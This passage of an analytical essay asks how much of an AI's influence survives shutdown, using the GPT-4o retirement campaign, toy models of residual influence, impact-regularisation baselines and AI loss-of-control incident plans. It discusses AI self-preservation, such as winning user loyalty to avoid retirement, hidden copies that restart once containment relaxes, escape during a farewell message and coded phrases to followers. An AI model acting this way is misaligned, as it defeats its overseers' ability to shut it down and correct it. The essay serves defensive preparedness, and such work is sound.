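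The later campaign also meets the usual test for goal-directed action. When OpenAI refused to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, supporters asked it to release the model's weights. When it didn't, they asked it to promise not to delete them, which would at least make it possible to restore the model later.

More complicated demands attracted fewer people. The petition for GPT-4o's weights had only 472 signatures by October, about 2% as many as the petition to keep the model in ChatGPT. Fewer people may have heard of it, but its demand was also harder to understand, and most users couldn't run such a large model themselves.

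Restoring a model under its old name may not satisfy the users who asked for it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o many times, and the July coalition wanted the version from March 2025, which is not among the dated versions in the API. In September 2025, users who had selected GPT-4o discovered that ChatGPT was sending some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model. OpenAI described this as a safety measure, but the users started a new petition against it.

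Restoring the AI differs from everything else its supporters might do because it would bring back their coordinator. An AI that had been running a group could then correct outdated plans, settle quarrels that arose while it was gone and start recruiting again. Its supporters would not need to have followed its other goals very closely in the meantime, as long as they got it restored.

GPT-4o did little to coordinate its supporters. It talked with each user separately and, as far as anyone has shown, could not pass news from one supporter to another. When it returned in August, many people got their companion back, but the movement did not gain a leader. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which could publish posts and contact people on its own, could have done more to coordinate supporters.

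Lopez suspects that later models will learn from this episode that such campaigns can work. AI companies collect training data from the internet, where accounts of the episode are widespread, so a model could plausibly learn of the tactic without having tried it.

### Whose goal was it?

VentureBeat reports that one critic, Terre, thinks GPT-4o's training made it so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. OpenAI had trained the model partly on people's ratings of its answers, and in April 2025 it had to withdraw an update that made the model agree with almost anything users said. A model can win defenders this way without aiming to, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o was trying to stay in service.

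The definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents* suggests how researchers could show that GPT-4o won its users' loyalty in order to survive. They would need evidence that it would have treated users differently if their loyalty had made no difference to its survival. The campaigners' own account is evidence against this. They say that after the January announcement, OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as positive and safe. If the model followed that instruction, users campaigned to keep it despite its responses, not because of them.

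GPT-4o's users also had their own reasons to object. Writers wanted a collaborator whose habits they knew, and lonely people wanted company. In November 2026, after OpenAI announced that it would retire a ChatGPT voice feature on 11 December, some users started a petition called *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*. Its demands closely resemble those of the GPT-4o campaign, though nobody supposes that a voice setting has goals. People protest when a company takes away something they use, so protest alone is not a sign that an AI's goals are still being pursued after it is shut down.

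This may also explain why the campaign succeeded in August but failed in February. Some users had wanted warmth or help with creative work rather than GPT-4o in particular. Once newer models offered more of that, those users had less reason to protest, and OpenAI had less reason to listen to the rest. An AI that relies on its supporters' own interests can lose those supporters to any substitute that serves them well enough.

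OpenAI also didn't fully shut the model down. Anyone willing to use the API could still talk to GPT-4o after February, and BlueBeba was using it for live video conversations in October. GPT-4o may therefore still have been influencing some of the people who drove the campaign. Other models could also play the same personas, so any effect that continued after February may still have depended on an AI.

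The case still gives some support to the view that an AI's influence can persist. A single conversation with an AI loses most of its effect within months, but some people who had talked with GPT-4o for a year or more were still campaigning eight months after it left ChatGPT, and were adjusting their demands over time. They had already got the model back once, and one more success would restore it again.

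Those who expect influence to scatter can point out that the campaign has won nothing since August 2025. Its main petition has nearly stopped growing, its vigil drew a few dozen people, and many of the users Lopez followed went back to their old hobbies within weeks. They can also point out that, apart from the AI-rights advocates in Lopez's essay, the campaigners were trying to get a product back, so the case shows very little about whether people would pursue an AI's goals in the wider world. The scattering view is stronger on that narrower question, although GPT-4o may have had no such goals for its users to pursue.

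The shutdown scheduled for 14 January 2027 should be a somewhat better test than the one in February 2026, because nearly all remaining users will lose GPT-4o itself. If the campaign is still changing its tactics a year later, its members can no longer be getting their motivation from talking to the model.

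## How much shutdown removes

After GPT-4o was withdrawn from ChatGPT, developers could still use it, so the shutdown was only partial. Even a complete shutdown removes some kinds of an AI's influence more than others. Lu (2026) notes in *Safe AI Evaluation* that stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop work it has already started.

| What shutdown does to the influence | Examples | What could end it later |
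|---|---|---|
| Ends it at once | New persuasion, changes of plan, rulings in disputes | – |
| Leaves it to fade | Changed opinions, volunteers' enthusiasm | Time, opposing arguments |
| Leaves it in place | Contracts, trusts, copied text | Cancellation, an end date, deletion |
| May let it grow | Groups that recruit, activities that pay, campaigns to restore the AI | Loss of interest or money |

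What ends at once is mostly the coordinator's work, though the damage from losing it may not show until circumstances change.

Some carriers belong in more than one row. For example, people may lose interest in a standing instruction long before anybody withdraws it. Shutdown can also make an AI's influence grow by giving its followers a grievance, as when OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 led many private users to campaign publicly.

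### Adding up what remains

A rough estimate needs three numbers for each carrier. Let w be its contribution to the originator's goal at the moment of shutdown, s(t) the share of its activity that continues after time t, and f(t) the goal fidelity of that activity. Then

influence remaining after time t = sum of w × s(t) × f(t) over all carriers

Here is an example with invented numbers, for an AI whose whole contribution to its goal was 100 points at shutdown:

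| Carrier | At shutdown (w) | Share active after a year (s) | Goal fidelity (f) | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own action | 50 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Followers | 30 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Commitments | 15 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| Published work | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total | 100 | | | 14.7 |

Half the AI's influence disappears at shutdown, and another 35 percentage points go during the first year as followers lose interest and drift. Commitments, which made up only 15% of the influence at the start, account for almost three quarters of what remains. That share depends on when it is measured. If all the commitments are five-year contracts, their 10.8 points will be gone in the sixth year.

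If the followers have a lasting organisation, with s at 0.7 and f at 0.6, they contribute 12.6 points instead of 3, and the total rises to 24.3, still short of the original 100. To make up the difference at the same fidelity, the organisation would have to grow to almost five times the followers' original activity.

An active organisation can also leave less behind than a scattered one. Fidelity (f) can fall below zero if people start to work against the goal, for example by turning the park's neighbours against all clean-ups. With s at 0.7 and f at −0.2, the followers subtract 4.2 points, leaving 7.5.

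Restoration can matter more than any of this. In the first version of the example, a 10% chance that somebody fully restores the AI and its influence raises the expected total to

0.9 × 14.7 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 23

If the chance of full restoration is about 13% or more, that possibility accounts for over half of the expected total. Assuming full restoration is generous, though, because followers who have left don't all return on the day the AI does. If a restored AI regained only its own 50 points, the expected total would be just under 20.

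The formula also treats the carriers as independent, but commitments last longer when somebody defends them, as Marin County's officials defended Beryl Buck's bequest. If an AI's followers scatter, fewer people will notice when a firm stops honouring its contract, so an s of 0.8 for commitments may be too high when s for followers is only 0.2.

### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

Researchers have measured s best, in the persuasion experiments, the studies of armed groups and Pew's survey of web pages. But a group can exist without doing much, and a page can stay online without readers, so these figures are probably closer to upper limits on s than to estimates of it. There seem to be no figures for an AI's commitments.

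Goal fidelity is much harder to measure. The experiment with the battalion commanders comes closest to doing so, but it covered only single decisions by trained officers. Nobody has followed an AI's supporters for a year and scored how closely their actions matched the AI's goal.

The weights are guesses too. An operator could count an AI's conversations and contracts, but would still have to judge how much each one advanced the goal. GPT-4o's return to ChatGPT is one successful restoration, which isn't enough to establish how likely restoration is.

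The example is therefore not a forecast for any real AI, but it shows which mistakes matter. Published work started with 5 points and has 0.9 left, so a mistake about it could change the total by at most 4.1 points, unless its audience grows. A mistake of ten percentage points about the chance of full restoration would change the total by 8.5 points.

### What would have happened anyway

A count of what continues after shutdown can include things people would have done without the AI. Researchers who train AI agents to avoid side effects face a similar problem, because they have to decide which changes in the world to blame on the agent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

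total reward = reward for the task − β × distance from the baseline

The number β sets how heavily side effects count. The baseline is the state of the world against which they compare the agent's results, and they discuss three:

- The starting state is the world before the agent did anything. This baseline blames the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of their simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and an agent that tries to keep the world as it was takes the dish off the belt.
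- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

In these simulations, "doing nothing" has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, so the baselines translate easily to a shutdown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Devoe Park would get 40 clean-ups next year if the AI kept running, 16 if its operator shut it down now, and 10 if it had never run. Then

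removed by shutdown = 40 − 16 = 24

left over from the AI = 16 − 10 = 6

The share of the AI's influence that survived is 6 out of 30, or 20%. Counting only clean-ups would wrongly give 16 out of 40, or 40%. The share could even be negative. If the city would have hired a crew for 20 clean-ups a year, but didn't because the AI's volunteers seemed to be doing enough, the park ends up with four fewer clean-ups a year than if the AI had never existed.

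The choice of baseline matters most for delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the agent can no longer prevent it, so a stepwise comparison treats the broken vase as normal. Likewise, a contract that an AI signed in March is part of the baseline by June. *Low impact agency* (2023) discusses a baseline in which the agent stops acting from now on, as it would after a shutdown. That baseline includes everything the AI has already set in motion, so the AI's dispersed influence comes out as zero.

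The usual remedy is a rollout, in which researchers simulate two futures where the agent does nothing more. One starts after its latest action and the other from the state it would be in without that action, and the agent is penalized for the difference. Researchers have to decide how far ahead to look, and *Low impact agency* points out that a fixed window misses whatever happens after it ends. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up all future steps, giving later ones less weight. If each day counts 1% less than the day before, everything more than a year ahead gets only about 2.6% of the total weight (0.99^365). A five-year contract would therefore be penalized mostly for its effects in the first few months.

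Rollouts can also fail to make an agent prevent harm it has set in motion. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open the door of a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. A stepwise approach penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so it gains nothing by closing the door. It does have a reason to close the door if the penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened had it never left the house. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with inaction from the beginning, though they leave open how to define inaction where there is no obvious way of doing nothing.

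That baseline also has a drawback, called offsetting. For example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed without the agent. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that offsetting is sometimes desirable and sometimes not. An AI that cancels its unfinished contracts before shutdown is offsetting in a desirable way. If it also scattered litter in Devoe Park to return the park to its original state, it would be undoing a benefit, as the agent did with the vase. An instruction to "leave no lasting influence" doesn't distinguish between the two.

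Outside a simulation, nobody can observe what would have happened if the AI had never run. The persuasion experiments use control groups to estimate this, so their results are already net effects. An AI that has worked in public has no control group, though researchers could compare its parks with similar ones. They would also have to account for which followers stay active. Those still active a year later are probably the ones who, like Alice in Philadelphia, had the strongest reasons of their own, so they were also the most likely to have done something similar without the AI. The AI may therefore deserve less credit for activity that lasts longer.

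### Who could call the followers off?

One objection to shutdown is that it may remove the only party the AI's followers would obey if told to stop. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier who kept fighting for decades after World War II ended, surrendered only when his old commander relieved him of duty. If an AI has told people never to trust its operator, the operator's announcements may make them more determined, and the AI can no longer correct what it told them.

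There seems to be no direct evidence on whether an AI could call off its followers, but the invented example illustrates the stakes. Suppose the AI's goal is harmful and its followers have the lasting organisation that contributes 12.6 points. If the AI could get 60% of them to stop and the operator only 30%, letting the AI speak would remove an extra 3.8 points. But if the AI used the opportunity to escape and regained all its influence, the total would rise from 24.3 to 100. Letting it speak is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such an escape is below about 5%.

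5% is a demanding standard for an AI that has been resisting its operator. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a contained but still running system could resist removal by persuading or deceiving people, perhaps with the same methods that freed it. The AI would also have little reason to give the message honestly, since its followers are still working for its goal.

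An operator can shut an AI down without silencing it completely. The AI could write a farewell message that the operator reads, edits and publishes after the shutdown. This removes the danger of a live conversation, although the message could contain a phrase that only the AI's followers would understand. Followers may also suspect that the operator wrote the message or forced the AI to write it. A digital signature would show that it came from someone with the AI's key, but the operator may have that key too.

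Some people will accept the operator speaking in the AI's place more readily than others. A cleaning firm with a contract will usually accept the operator's word, because the operator is the party it can bill or sue. Volunteers who came out of curiosity will probably accept it too, since they have no reason to distrust it. Devoted followers are harder to convince. GPT-4o's supporters were campaigning against its operator, and anyone can claim to speak for an AI whose operator is anonymous, as MJ Rathbun's was. *the need for crisis preparedness as an arm of ai governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of who should address the public in an AI emergency when "false messages flood their feeds". Someone the followers already respect, such as the organiser of their local group, might be more convincing than the operator or a government.

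This weakens the objection. An AI whose followers are dangerous enough to need calling off often shouldn't be trusted to do it. If the AI is harmless and merely gave out the wrong address, a correction from the operator is normally enough. The objection is strongest when the AI is honest, its followers are devoted, and its operator is retiring it for an unrelated reason, such as cost. In that case, it would be sensible to have the AI release its followers before the shutdown, while it can still answer their questions.

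### What the incident plans cover

Several organisations have published plans for responding to an AI that gets out of control. These plans deal mainly with finding the system, stopping it and keeping it stopped.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is one of the earlier reports, written for the research organisation RAND. It mainly recommends a shared definition of loss of control, clear rules about when to raise the alarm, and fast, flexible containment. It also recommends that governments protect the weights of AI models. None of the recommendations in its summary concerns people the AI has persuaded or agreements the AI has made.

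Gruetzemacher is more specific about containment, listing five kinds of infrastructure that an AI operating worldwide would need: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. The response grows with the danger, from isolating one system to cutting off networks and finally shutting down the power supply, which could harm billions of people. But cutting the power doesn't change anyone's mind or invalidate contracts.

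Gruetzemacher takes seriously the possibility that an AI could be restored after shutdown. An AI might hide copies of itself on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When news reports show that the authorities are relaxing their emergency measures, the program sends a prompt that the AI wrote in advance, and the AI starts up again. This standing instruction would need no human follower. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to eliminate the threat before they lift containment.

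His plan treats people as a way for the AI to attack or escape, but gives no steps for dealing with those it has already persuaded. His plan for recovery focuses on government, digital systems, finance and supply chains, and doesn't mention the AI's outstanding commitments. He considers only catastrophes, though, in which a few unfinished contracts would be a minor worry. A more relevant weakness is his assumption that accidental incidents stop once responders disconnect the systems involved. That may be true of trading programs that react to one another within milliseconds, but people who have acted on the systems' output will carry on.

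*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists the manipulation of vulnerable users and human operators among seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI. An organisation that watched for this sign before a shutdown would have at least a partial list of people to contact afterwards.

The newest official plan is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026 by three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The plan's ten voluntary practices include shutting down undesired activity (the sixth), coordinating with affected parties (the eighth) and sharing information publicly (the tenth). When coordinating with affected parties, an organisation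 could contact people whom the AI had persuaded or made agreements with.

The agencies' definition of an incident also extends beyond infrastructure and can include an AI contacting outsiders or moving money without authorisation, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. But it covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the AI to take. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh would probably qualify if the agent acted alone, but not if its operator ordered it. Persuasion and contracts that the operator approved fall outside the definition, although they can last just as long. The practices are also mainly for companies training or testing AI agents, whereas an AI builds up most of its influence after release.

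The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should preserve a model's weights as far as investigators need them, which may make it easier to restore the AI. Deleting every copy would rule out restoration but would also destroy evidence of what the AI did, possibly including whom it had influenced and how. A reasonable compromise is to keep the weights offline and decide in advance who may run them and for what purpose.

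NIST is still revising its general guidance on incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a new part may cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. Advice about what an AI leaves behind after shutdown would fit there.

### Preparing for a shutdown

In the example, most of what was left after a year was in commitments, which are also the easiest part to deal with in advance. If all of them had ended within six months, the total would have been 3.9 points instead of 14.7. Deleting every copy of the AI's published work would have removed only another 0.9 points and would have been much harder.

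An operator first needs a record of who made each commitment, what it requires, how much money is involved, when it ends and who may cancel it. An AI working against its operator may leave things out, so the record should come from systems the AI can't edit, such as the bank account it pays from and the service that signs its contracts. The operator of an AI-run advertising agency could then cancel its bookings in an afternoon.

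Each commitment and instruction also needs an end date, after which it lapses unless a person renews it. A contract could end 60 days after the AI stops running unless the operator confirms it. Onoda's orders had no end date. The drawback is that useful commitments lapse too. A city that relies on weekly cleaning needs the crew to keep coming next year, so somebody has to renew the contract or transfer it to another party.

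Finally, the operator should tell the people affected. Firms and officials need to know who is responsible for their agreements. People following the AI's instructions need to know that it has stopped, which instructions still hold, and whom to ask about the rest. Those who received false information from it need a correction, preferably soon, since other people may already be repeating it. The operator therefore has to be able to reach all these people without the AI, which may mean keeping contact details that privacy rules would otherwise require the operator to delete.

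Governments and companies could practise all this in the exercises they already hold. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to recommend a US response. A similar exercise could begin the morning after a successful shutdown, with a list of the AI's contracts, a crowd outside the data centre and several people claiming to speak for the AI.
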